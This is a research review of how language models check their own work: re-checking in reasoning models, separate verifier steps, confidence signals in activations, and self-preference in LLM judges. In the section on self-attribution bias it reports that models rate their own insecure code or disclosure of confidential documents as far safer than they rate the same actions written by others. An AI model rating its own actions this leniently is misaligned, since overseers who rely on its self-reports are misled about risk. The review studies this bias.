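### Re-checking inside a reasoning model

Reasoning models often keep checking after they reach an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this changes the answer. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of maths problems. They used another model to mark every place where a solution reached a possible answer, so they could compare each answer with the next.

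In over 90% of cases, the next answer repeated the previous one, whether it was right or wrong. Changes from wrong to right usually made up less than 2% of cases. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models re-checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where they had more errors to find.

The 90% figure understates the value of re-checking, because most first answers to the easier problems were right, and confirming a right answer is the correct result. A fairer measure is the share of errors that re-checking removes. When Kang and colleagues stopped one model, Qwen3-8B, as soon as a small detector found a first answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Letting it continue had therefore removed about a fifth of its errors. On the easiest set, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, so continuing had removed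 more than half. Some of the difference may come from the detector stopping the model too early. The study also leaves out mistakes that a model notices and fixes before its first complete answer.

Training appears to improve the first answer far more than the re-checking. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the 7B model and 4.6 in the 32B model, while the contribution of re-checking grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points. In another experiment, they trained models to imitate solutions and varied the share of those solutions that included a successful correction, from none to all. Raising that share did not make the models better at replacing wrong answers with right ones.

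The later study by Chen and colleagues is more encouraging. They gave models half-finished solutions with deliberate mistakes, based on 1,545 problems, and asked them to continue. A model trained to judge its own answers recovered from the mistakes much more often than the original model, while one trained to answer recovered only slightly more often. Rewarding correct verdicts may teach a skill that imitating corrections doesn't, although the two studies used different tests. There is less evidence outside maths, but *Illusions of reflection* (2025) describes systematic failures when models reflect on an open-ended task.

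### Making the check a separate step

A model can also check its work in a fresh session, without the reasoning that produced it. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that does this. A generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for flaws and a reviser tries to fix them, until the verifier approves or the attempts run out. All three use the same Gemini model.

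Feng and colleagues separated the steps because the model then recognised flaws it had overlooked while writing. They offer two possible reasons for the missed flaws. Training may encourage a model to guess or bluff, and a long train of thought may make a wrong conclusion seem better supported than it is. They tested neither explanation and do not report how many flaws only the separate step caught.

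The paper does report how reliable the whole system is. On 30 problems of Olympiad difficulty, the system answered 29 and scored 96% on those. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% but got over 82% of those right. It did better on both sets than its underlying model did without the separate steps, even when that model used more computation.

Results on unsolved problems were much worse. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the team ran Aletheia on 700 open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The verifier let through 212 answers. Mathematicians could grade 200 of them and found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, which left 13 useful answers. Even if all 488 withheld attempts were wrong,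 the system held back only 78% of its wrong attempts.

Fewer of the attempts at research problems were right to begin with, which could explain this even if the verifier was no worse at checking them. Suppose a checker rejects 78% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If half of all answers are right, about 80% of those it accepts will be right. If only a tenth are right, about 31% of those it accepts will be. So a verifier that works well on exercises can accept mostly wrong answers on harder problems, even if its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same.

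Other systems separate the roles for similar reasons. *QED* (2026) describes a system whose developers found that the prover and verifier reasoned in circles when they shared a context. With GPT-5.5 in both roles but separate contexts, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 proofs. That is strict, but the acceptance rate doesn't show how many good proofs it rejected. Strict checkers do reject some good proofs. In a case study in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a checking agent failed three times to approve a valid proof by Aletheia, largely because the proof relied on an unstated assumption. The agent had also raised a false objection, which it withdrew once the researchers supplied the assumption and a sketch of the solution.

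By late 2026, developers had divided the work further. OSVerify, covered in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), uses one agent to identify possible errors and another to confirm them, much like DeepSeek's verifier and meta-verifier. Other systems store intermediate results for later use. *Turing Agent* (2026) points out that two of them, Danus and Ansatz, accept these results after a language model reviews them, without formal proof. A single wrongly approved result could therefore affect every later argument that relies on it.

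### Another check or another sample?

The computation used to check an answer could instead produce another answer. Lu and colleagues provide a way to compare the two uses. If a model keeps answering until its checker accepts an answer, its accuracy approaches the share of accepted answers that are right. In their experiments, with up to ten attempts per problem, this relationship predicted the actual gains well.

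The cost depends on how often the checker accepts. If it accepts three quarters of all answers, the model needs 4/3 attempts on average, each with one answer and one check. Suppose that a check costs as much as an answer, and that the checker rejects half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. The table compares this method with a vote among three answers, which costs about the same. (The model picks at random if all three differ.)

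| Chance that one answer is right | Answering until accepted | Average cost, in answers | Vote of three, wrong answers identical | Vote of three, wrong answers all different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 2.7 | 65% | 74% |
| 30% | 44% | 3.2 | 22% | 36% |

When the model is usually right and its mistakes are scattered, voting does as well as checking. Checking is better when the model tends to repeat the same mistake, especially on questions it usually gets wrong, because voting then tends to select the wrong answer. That advantage will often be smaller than the table suggests, since a model that keeps making a mistake is also likely to approve it when checking.

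The same comparison applies to re-checking inside a reasoning model. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B used about 15,100 tokens per problem when it ran to the end and 10,600 when it stopped at its first answer, so four of the shorter solutions use fewer tokens than three full ones. If a vote among the four were more accurate than a vote among the three, voting on shorter solutions would be a better use of the tokens than re-checking, even though re-checking removes a fifth of the errors in a single solution.

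Voting is rarely possible for proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have little in common. A system that has written 64 proofs needs another way to choose among them, which is a good reason for DeepSeek and Google to spend so much computation on checking. But the first few checks of each proof are easier to justify than the sixtieth. If a model cannot recognise a particular flaw, checking the proof again will not reveal it, but a new proof might take a different route and avoid the flaw.

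## How a system can recognise an error it has just made

Another check can reveal a flaw only if it draws on something that the original answer did not. Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct an answer does not give the correct one at once, and the same principle helps to answer that question. The clearest account of this principle comes from research on people. In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) compared three mathematical models of how people judge a choice they have just made.

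### Three models of confidence

Suppose a person has to say whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right. Let d be the true direction, −1 for left and 1 for right. The dots produce an internal signal, x₁, which varies around d because perception is noisy:

x₁ ~ N(d, σ₁²)

The variable x₁ follows a bell curve with mean d and standard deviation σ₁. The person's choice, a, is "right" (1) if x₁ is above zero and "left" (−1) otherwise. Confidence is the probability that a equals d, given the information available when the person judges the choice.

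In the *first-order* model, the signal that drives the choice also determines the confidence. If both directions are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|x₁| / σ₁²))

The lowest possible value is 0.5, when x₁ is zero. It can't be lower, because a signal that favoured "left" would have made the person choose "left". The person can therefore feel unsure but can never conclude that the choice was probably wrong.

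The *postdecisional* model adds a second, equally noisy piece of evidence, x₂, that arrives after the choice:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−2a(x₁ + x₂) / σ₁²))

If σ₁ is 1 and the person chose "right" on a weak signal of 0.2, new evidence of −1 brings the total to −0.8 and lowers confidence in that choice to 17%. The person now knows that the choice was probably a mistake.

In the *second-order* model, the process that judges the choice has its own signal, x₂, with standard deviation σ₂. It knows which choice the person made but has no access to x₁. The two signals may share some of their noise, and their correlation, ρ, measures how much. Their covariance is ρσ₁σ₂. Confidence is then proportional to a product:

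P(a = d | x₂, a) ∝ P(d = a | x₂) · P(a | x₂, d = a)

The first factor is what x₂ indicates about the direction of the dots. The second is how likely the person was to make this choice if it was right, and calculating this requires averaging over the possible values of x₁. Fleming and Daw point out that judging somebody else's choice requires the same calculation. If ρ is 1 and both signals are equally noisy, x₂ is identical to x₁ and the model reduces to the first-order model.

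### A worked case

Let both signals have a standard deviation of 1 and share no noise. The first choice is right 84% of the time, so the odds that it is right are 5.3 to 1 before considering x₂. The second signal multiplies these odds by exp(2ax₂). Confidence in the first choice therefore falls below 0.5 only if x₂ favours the other choice with a strength of more than 0.83.

Out of 1,000 choices, 841 are right and 159 are wrong. The second signal flags 90 of the wrong choices (57%) and 28 of the right ones (3%). Switching whenever confidence is below 0.5 leaves 903 right choices, raising accuracy from 84% to 90%. The second signal is no better than the first, but it is often right when the first is wrong.

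The person also has to know how reliable the first choice was. Somebody who switched whenever the second signal, x₂, pointed the other way would catch 84% of the errors but also abandon 16% of the right choices. Accuracy would stay at 84%, because this person would be following the second signal instead of the first. With two options, every switch either repairs an error or creates one, so switching helps only if h/f, the share of errors caught divided by the share of right choices abandoned, exceeds 5.3. This person's h/f equals that threshold, while the more careful rule achieves 17.

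The table shows how noise and correlation change the result when σ₁ stays at 1.

| Noise in second signal (σ₂) | Correlation (ρ) | Errors flagged (h) | Right choices flagged (f) | Accuracy after switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 94% | 1% | 98% |
| 1 | 0 | 57% | 3% | 90% |
| 2 | 0 | 12% | 2% | 85% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 30% | 3% | 86% |
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 84% |

A noisy second signal rarely provides enough evidence to overturn a choice. A correlated one tends to be wrong in the same cases as the first, and with full correlation and equal noise it never detects an error. (Correlation also matters when one model checks another, as the next section explains.)

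Remembering the original evidence also helps, because a choice based on weak evidence then takes little new evidence to overturn. With the same two independent signals, a person who retained x₁, as in the postdecisional model, would flag 67% of errors and 3% of correct choices, and reach an accuracy of 92%.

### Telling the models apart

A person rejecting their own choice outright is better evidence of a second signal than lower confidence after wrong choices. Even in the first-order model, wrong choices tend to come from weaker signals, so confidence can have an AUROC well above 0.5 without a second signal.

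The second-order model also predicts that making a choice changes how well people can judge it, because the choice reveals something about x₁. In an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, which Fleming and Daw found after running their simulations, participants decided whether a word solved an anagram they had studied. Their confidence ratings distinguished right from wrong decisions better when they gave them after deciding than just before. Confidence was also lower after the decision, as the model predicts, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

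The effect of correlation is less settled. Fleming and Daw describe a rival model of confidence in memory in which a stronger correlation makes people better at judging their answers, because their confidence follows the evidence behind the answer more closely. They call for experiments to decide between the two models.

### Why people notice their slips

*Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) reviews experiments that the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt began in the 1960s, in which people had to respond quickly to simple stimuli. They reliably detected and corrected their own errors without feedback, but became worse at this when the stimulus appeared only briefly or when the next one followed soon after the response. Both findings suggest that people detect errors by continuing to process the stimulus after they respond. Rabbitt compared this to a committee that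 decides before all the votes are in and discovers its mistake as the rest arrive.

In people, correcting an error was partly separate from knowing about it. Corrections could begin within 10 to 20 milliseconds of the error, and people sometimes made them even when told not to. Reporting an error took longer, and distraction impaired it more. In one type of eye-movement task, people corrected all their errors but noticed only about half of them. People can therefore repair errors without detecting them, as Claude 3 Haiku probably did when it repaired more maths errors than it flagged.

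Murphy, Robertson and colleagues (2015), in *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments*, recorded electrical brain activity in 28 people during a similar task. Participants saw a series of colour words and pressed a button for each one, unless the word matched the colour of its letters or repeated the previous word. They pressed a second button when they noticed a mistake, which they did for 68% of their wrong presses. A brain signal that built up before the first press kept rising after errors that people reported, but on average did not after correct presses or unreported errors. The faster the signal rose, the sooner people reported the error.

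Participants typically reported an error more than half a second after the word had disappeared, so they were not simply looking at it for longer. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the brain gathers evidence specifically that the choice was wrong, partly from a frontal area that responds to conflict between actions. The recordings are correlational, but they fit a process that does more than continue the original decision.

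All these experiments involve errors people make in haste. Yeung and Summerfield note that when a task is hard because the evidence is ambiguous, people are often unsure but rarely certain that they made a mistake. Further processing helps most when the answer was available and the person responded too soon.

### What would count as a second signal in a language model?

After answering, a language model can process the question together with its completed answer, which did not exist when it chose the first word. It receives no new evidence about the world, but the earlier finding that models can verify some facts they cannot state suggests that processing the completed answer could help it recognise an error.

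A language model's equivalent of a first-order signal is the probability it gave to the tokens of its answer. Researchers at Google DeepMind argue that a model relying only on this signal could not detect its errors at temperature zero, because the software always picks the most probable token. This argument is too strong for open questions, where the most probable answer can still have only a 30% chance of being right, and a first-order system could correctly call it doubtful. Picking the most probable token at each step also does not guarantee the most probable answer overall. A better test is whether a model's verdicts depend on something other than its token probabilities.

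The DeepMind team looked for such a signal inside the model. At every token, a model computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and updates it in successive layers. These activations can use information from earlier tokens but not later ones. If a prompt contains a question, an answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating, the activations at the line break can reflect the question and the answer but not the request. Any assessment of the answer found there must have formed before the model read the request.

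In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found a confidence signal in a model's line-break activations. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. When they copied these activations from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence, the model's confidence rating fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two questions with similar ratings did not have this effect, so the activations carried information about confidence and not just about the particular answer.

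They also blocked the flow of information between positions. With a short prompt, blocking the rating position's access to the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking its direct access to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. With a longer prompt, blocking access to the line break made no difference, probably because the information had reached the rating through the words in between. The line-break activations explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for token probabilities.

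### Does the signal detect errors?

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), the team then tested whether the same activations help a model find and correct its mistakes. They had Gemma answer 7,227 trivia questions at temperature zero, without writing any reasoning, and state its confidence. Next, they showed Gemma each answer, asked whether it was correct, and finally asked for the correct answer.

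Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. The paper's labels for these results are easy to misread because "correct" is the positive verdict.

| Label in the paper | Meaning | In the notation used here |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | Right answer confirmed | 1 − f |
| Miss | Right answer flagged | f |
| False alarm | Wrong answer confirmed | 1 − h |
| Correct rejection | Wrong answer flagged | h |

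The paper's high "false-alarm" rate therefore means that Gemma missed most of its errors. In the terms used here, Gemma's false-alarm rate was only about 2% and its detection rate was a little over 30%. It rarely flagged an error, but it was usually right when it did.

Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, but not all of the gain came from detected errors. Gemma changed 856 wrong answers, including 328 it had just judged correct. About a third of the changes succeeded whether or not Gemma had flagged the answer as wrong, so nearly four in ten of the successful corrections probably did not depend on its verdict.

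Kumaran and colleagues argue that the improvement must come from a separate evaluation, since the model would otherwise have repeated its most probable answer. But the first prompt banned reasoning, and the second answers were often longer and included some reasoning. GPT-4o graded both sets, and its grades agreed with exact text matching on 93% of first answers but only 84% of second ones. The chance to reason, or more lenient grading of longer answers, could explain some of the 3.7-point improvement.

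### Predicting the verdict and predicting the truth

Gemma's stated confidence predicted its later verdicts better than its token probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.67. AUROC measures how well a score separates the answers Gemma confirmed from those it flagged. Among wrong answers only, the figures were 0.70 and 0.53, so token probabilities barely predicted which errors Gemma would catch. This is good evidence that its verdicts depend on a different signal.

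Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 for predicting whether the first answer was right, and token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.76. As in the worked case, a second signal can be useful without being more accurate than the first, provided that it is wrong in different cases.

Kumaran and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to predict Gemma's verdict on its own answer from the activations at the line break. The probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.99 over all answers and 0.96 among wrong ones, so Gemma had in effect reached its verdict before the prompt asked for one. The researchers conclude that the model holds more information about its own accuracy than it reports. But the probe learned to predict Gemma's verdicts, and Gemma judged most of its wrong answers correct, so even a probe that predicted those verdicts perfectly would miss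 the same errors.

One claim is that the activations also show which errors the model can repair. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe only weakly predicted whether the new answer would be right (AUROC 0.61). Neither Gemma's stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted this.

It did better when GPT-4o had supplied the wrong answers, with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.86. Gemma accepted 31% of GPT-4o's plausible wrong answers, 11% of its obviously wrong ones and 2% of those about an unrelated subject. But correcting GPT-4o's errors was a different task from correcting its own. Gemma had already answered about three quarters of the questions correctly, so it often only had to return to an answer it knew. When it revised its own errors, it had always answered incorrectly the first time.

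### Causal tests and replications

A probe can find information that a model never uses. To test whether Gemma used the line-break activations, Kumaran and colleagues scrambled the answer it was checking and measured how well its verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones, using d′, which is zero when there is no separation. On 1,000 test questions, scrambling reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, in one middle layer, raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Restoring the original activations at the next token had no effect, although a probe could read the verdict there too.

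Removing the information at the line break made almost no difference to Gemma's performance. In one middle layer, removing the information at the last token of the answer lowered d′ to 0.82, and removing it at both positions lowered d′ to 0.31. The two positions apparently hold overlapping information. Restored activations could contain a copy of the answer as well as a judgement of it, so this test can't fully separate the two. The earlier swaps between questions make a stored judgement more plausible, although they tested stated confidence rather than verdicts.

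Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model, showed much the same pattern on 3,500 trivia questions. It flagged about half of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, and its accuracy rose from 58.5% to 63.2%. It flagged a larger share of its errors than Gemma did, which is another reason not to assume that detection improves steadily with size. However, the two models came from different families and answered different numbers of questions. The probe predicted successful repairs somewhat better for Qwen than for Gemma, with an AUROC of 0.68.

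Kumaran and colleagues also had Gemma judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the subset of items they studied most closely, Gemma flagged 66% of its wrong answers and 45% of its right ones, which is poor discrimination. Accuracy still rose from 59.4% to 66.1%. Gemma kept most of the right answers it had flagged, and when it changed a flagged wrong answer, the new one was right 90% of the time. This weak check was enough to improve accuracy because there were only three possible labels. The probe predicted successful repairs with an AUROC of 0.86 on this task, but a probe trained on one task did not predict successful repairs on the other.

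### A hidden correction in reasoning models

Trivia answers are only a few words long, but *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen et al., 2026) looked for a similar signal in models that reason at length. The researchers inserted a wrong sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into a model's reasoning and let the model continue. In one case, the reasoning carried the mistake through to a total of $20, but the model still gave the correct final answer, $18.

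Researchers inserted mistakes into the reasoning of three models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On school maths, 55% to 78% of the models' runs contained a hidden correction, meaning that the reasoning reached a wrong conclusion but the final answer was right. The models corrected the mistake openly in less than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B made open corrections in 43% of cases and hidden ones in 20%. Hidden corrections persisted on new problems, which is evidence against memorised answers. They also persisted when the researchers hid the question during the final answer, so the models were not simply solving the problem again.

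Phan and colleagues then compared the activations in runs with a hidden correction and in normal runs. The average difference, which they call a *critique vector*, was linked to words such as "wait", "nope" and "actually". They also had models check maths solutions written by other language models. Adding the vector to a model's activations during this task raised the share of faulty solutions in which it found the mistake by about 5 percentage points, and subtracting the vector lowered that share. With the vector added, Qwen3-4B also rejected slightly more correct solutions, so part of its gain may have come from a greater tendency to reject any solution.

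The hidden corrections nearly disappeared when the mistakes were the model's own. Without inserted errors, the model gave a right final answer after wrong reasoning on at most 1.9% of all problems. Most of the reasoning was right, so a fairer figure is the share of faulty reasoning that ended in a right answer, which ranged from zero to 11%. A model that would normally add 3 and 4 correctly has the knowledge to reject an inserted 6, but it lacks that advantage when its own knowledge led to the mistake.

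### Long reasoning

Other tests with altered reasoning had mixed results. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested models with 7 to 671 billion parameters. All sometimes recovered from inserted errors, even those without special training for it, but all except DeepSeek-R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026), models were only modestly good at noticing that somebody had altered their reasoning, and only when the prompt warned them that this was possible. They also struggled to locate the change.

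When a model makes an error itself, its activations can indicate that the solution is wrong without helping to correct it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that predicted, with an AUROC of 0.95, whether Qwen2.5-3B's maths solutions were right. The model's own ratings hardly differed, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. Yet when the probe chose among 12 solutions to each problem, it was right 62% of the time, compared with 75% for a majority vote. Asking the model to revise its solutions lowered accuracy by 3 points, and revising only the wrong ones raised it by just 1.

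The probe may have detected difficult problems more than faulty solutions, which would not help in choosing among solutions to the same problem. On 18 problems that the model solved in only some attempts, the probe's scores for right and wrong attempts overlapped heavily. If the scores are normally distributed, the difference corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.65.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied much longer reasoning by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They restarted failed solutions from many points to find where the model could still have reached the right answer. In some solutions, the model could no longer recover after a particular step. A probe trained to predict correctness missed 81% of these failures by the 8B model, giving them at least an even chance of being right. It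 missed 47% of the failures in which the model could still have succeeded from every point tested.

Overall, that probe had an AUROC of 0.81, while a classifier that used only features of the text, such as its length and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.77 for the 8B model and 0.78 for the 4B one. No single probe located the fatal step better than a rule that guessed a late step from the length of the reasoning. These failures are partly due to the probes, because another probe, trained differently on the same activations, recognised the solutions ruined by a single step more easily than the other solutions. Better methods might therefore find more information, but that would not show whether the models use it.

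Long reasoning also lacks the clear moment of decision on which the theory depends. Yeung and Summerfield raise the same problem for people, using the example of cycling along a winding road, where the rider adjusts continually and no single moment separates the decision from its evaluation. A trivia answer ends at a line break, but a chain of thought contains hundreds of provisional conclusions, each of which can influence how the model judges the others. When Kumaran and colleagues tested the reasoning model Magistral Small, they again found a confidence signal after the final answer, but information about confidence was also spread through the preceding reasoning. In their later paper, they suggest that reasoning models may use similar signals at intermediate points to decide when to backtrack, but neither model in that paper was a reasoning model.

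## Judging one's own work and judging another's

A language model may approve its own mistake for at least three reasons. It may lack the knowledge needed to see the mistake, which would also explain why it made the mistake in the first place. It may favour text in its own style (*self-preference*). Or its verdict may depend on where the text appears in the conversation, so that it accepts in its own earlier reply what it would reject in a user's message. Each reason calls for a different remedy, and researchers can separate them by changing one thing at a time.

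| What the researchers change | What they keep the same | What a change in the verdicts points to |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the text appears in the model's own reply or in a user's message | Checker and text | An effect of position |
| Whether the checker or another model wrote the wrong answer | Checker, question and position | Self-preference |
| Which model does the checking | Text and position | A difference in knowledge or skill |

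### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In one example, the error was giving 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. The model explained that the sum is 2 when the error was in the user's message, but when its own reply began with the error, it ended the reply there without correcting it.

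Tsui tested 14 models without reasoning training on three sets of errors. The first had 286 trivial questions like this one, and the second had 1,313 school maths solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake. The third had 448 harder maths solutions containing genuine mistakes by language models. The *self-correction blind spot* is

1 − (success rate with the error in the model's own reply) / (success rate with the error in the user's message)

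where success means reaching the right final answer. It averaged 64.5%. Adding the single word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

| Average success rate | Error in user's message | Error in own reply | Error in own reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

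"Wait" contains no information about the error, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors. Size did not reliably predict which models corrected them. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected 0.4% of the trivial errors in its own replies, while the older Qwen2.5-7B corrected 55.9%. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own replies than with errors in text from others.

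Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In five widely used collections of training examples, the median reply contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the median replies contained 30 and 170 such words. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Part of that reduction came from the model getting worse at correcting users' errors. On school maths, its success rate fell from 65.2% to 55.6% for errors in the user's message but rose from 1.9% to 36.3% for errors in its own reply, so most of the reduction came from the model getting better at correcting its own errors.

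The error's position also affected the model's activations. Tsui measured the difference and then shifted the activations towards the pattern for users' messages while the error stayed in the model's reply. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on school maths from 1.9% to 25.8%, whereas a random shift of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction, so it must work in some other way.

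Tsui didn't ask the models to check anything, so the 64.5% figure does not measure self-critique in the usual sense. A model replying to a user's false claim naturally assesses it, whereas a model continuing its own reply has to interrupt itself to do so. Tsui limits the conclusion to "conversational role" because the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. Every test item contained an error, so the results don't show how often models would flag correct answers as wrong. Adding "Wait" after correct answers might make models change some of them to wrong ones.

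The effect was much smaller for errors the models had made themselves. When Tsui moved such errors into a user's message, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the errors. Tsui calls this a lower bound on the errors the models knew enough to catch, although some corrections may have been lucky second attempts. The models may have lacked the knowledge to fix the rest, or noticed that something was wrong without finding the right answer.

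### Lenient ratings of finished work

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate computer code and other actions for correctness or risk. They separately varied who had produced the action and where it appeared. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, the model rated the action either in the same reply in which it produced it or in its next reply. *Self-attribution bias* means rating an action more favourably in these two conditions than in the baseline.

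For code, the researchers could check the ratings against software tests. GPT-5's ratings of its own code had an AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the next reply and 0.89 in the same reply, meaning that a failing program scored above a working one in about 1%, 8% and 11% of pairs. Ratings of failing code had risen more than ratings of working code, so a stricter cut-off could not restore the lost accuracy. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation made the code look like its own.

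GPT-5 could therefore recognise its faulty code, so missing knowledge does not explain the drop. Position alone does not explain it either, since it made no difference to Claude's AUROC. The bias was strongest when a model rated something it had actually written, although in one set of 200 computer-use scenarios it also appeared for actions the model had not produced.

Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. In one test, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code after writing it. The bias did not appear in every combination of model and task, and none of the tests involved the long series of actions that AI agents now carry out.

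Merely stating who had written the code had little effect. Average ratings of insecure code usually stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no author. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias either. This need not contradict Tsui's result for reasoning models, because those models met the error while they were still working on the answer. The models in the later study were judging finished work, usually without access to the reasoning behind it.

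Starting a new conversation is a simple remedy for this bias and doesn't require a second model. It may be one reason Google DeepMind's Aletheia, in a separate checking step, caught flaws it had overlooked while writing.

### Does a model favour its own style?

Many earlier studies found that models choose their own answers too often when comparing them with other models' answers. Some of those choices are correct because the model's own answer is better. Even a wrong choice may have nothing to do with who wrote the answer, since a model that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to tell which answer is right.

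Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a control for measuring self-preference. They took questions on which a model had given a worse answer than a competitor and measured how often it preferred its own. They then replaced its answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model and measured how often it preferred that one to the competitor's. Only the difference between the two rates counts as self-preference. In 37,448 comparisons based on four earlier studies, 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained with this control.

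That average hides large differences. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, self-preference grew with model size in the Qwen2.5 family.

| Model | Preferred its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer (points) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 53.9% | 2.8 | 173 |
| 7B | 52.8% | 10.3 | 111 |
| 14B | 60.0% | 12.9 | 70 |
| 32B | 67.6% | 17.1 | 66 |
| 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 | 50 |

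Among the Llama models, the excess rose from −12.6 points at 3B to 7.3 and 23.3 points in two 70B versions. But in competition maths, none of the Llama models showed self-preference, and GPT-4 preferred its own inferior news summaries less often than it preferred other models' inferior ones. The larger models made fewer mistakes, so their figures are based on fewer questions. The results were similar when Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements with the same wrong conclusion as the original, which suggests that the remaining excess is not just agreement with the conclusion.

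In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style altogether by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 sentences, 30 times over. The models then rated all the selections. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection about half the time, against 10% by chance. But self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections, giving one of two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time.

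Labels, however, did affect the ratings. On a scale from 1 to 7, a selection scored about 0.4 points higher when it was labelled as the judge's own than when it was labelled as another language model's, whoever had really made it. This effect may be similar in size to the one in Khullar and colleagues' study, even though they found that stated authorship hardly matters. The 0.4 points is about 7% of the seven-point scale, while their ratings stayed within half a point, or 5% of their scale. The two findings differ mostly in how they are described, because Khullar and colleagues were comparing the label's effect with the much larger effect of position.

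Comparing a model's judgments of its own work with those of other judges cannot separate self-preference from the effect of using the same knowledge to write and to judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that all eight models ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did. A model that has learned a medical error will repeat it in an answer and later accept it as correct, even if it has no preference for its own work.

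### People and their own arguments

People also judge their own reasoning more leniently than other people's. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) asked participants to give arguments for their answers to reasoning problems and then to evaluate other people's arguments on the same problems. One of the arguments presented as someone else's was actually the participant's own. Among participants who believed that someone else had written it, 56% rejected it in one experiment and 58% in the other. They were more likely to reject it if their original answer was invalid.

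These percentages exclude participants who noticed the switch. Those people may have thought harder about their arguments or felt more certain of them, so the rejection rate might be lower for people in general.

The human results share more with Khullar and colleagues' results than a tendency to be lenient. In both cases, judges became better at telling good work from bad when the author was disguised, and not simply harsher. But the people changed their verdicts because of what they believed about the author, while models respond much less to a statement about the author than to the position of the text. A new conversation is the better parallel to the disguised argument, because nothing in it shows that the model has already committed itself to the answer.

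The causes may also differ. People may want to defend a position they have taken, whereas Tsui's explanation for models requires only that their training data contain few self-corrections. Models could have learned the habit from polished human writing without sharing the motive.

### Is another model a better judge?

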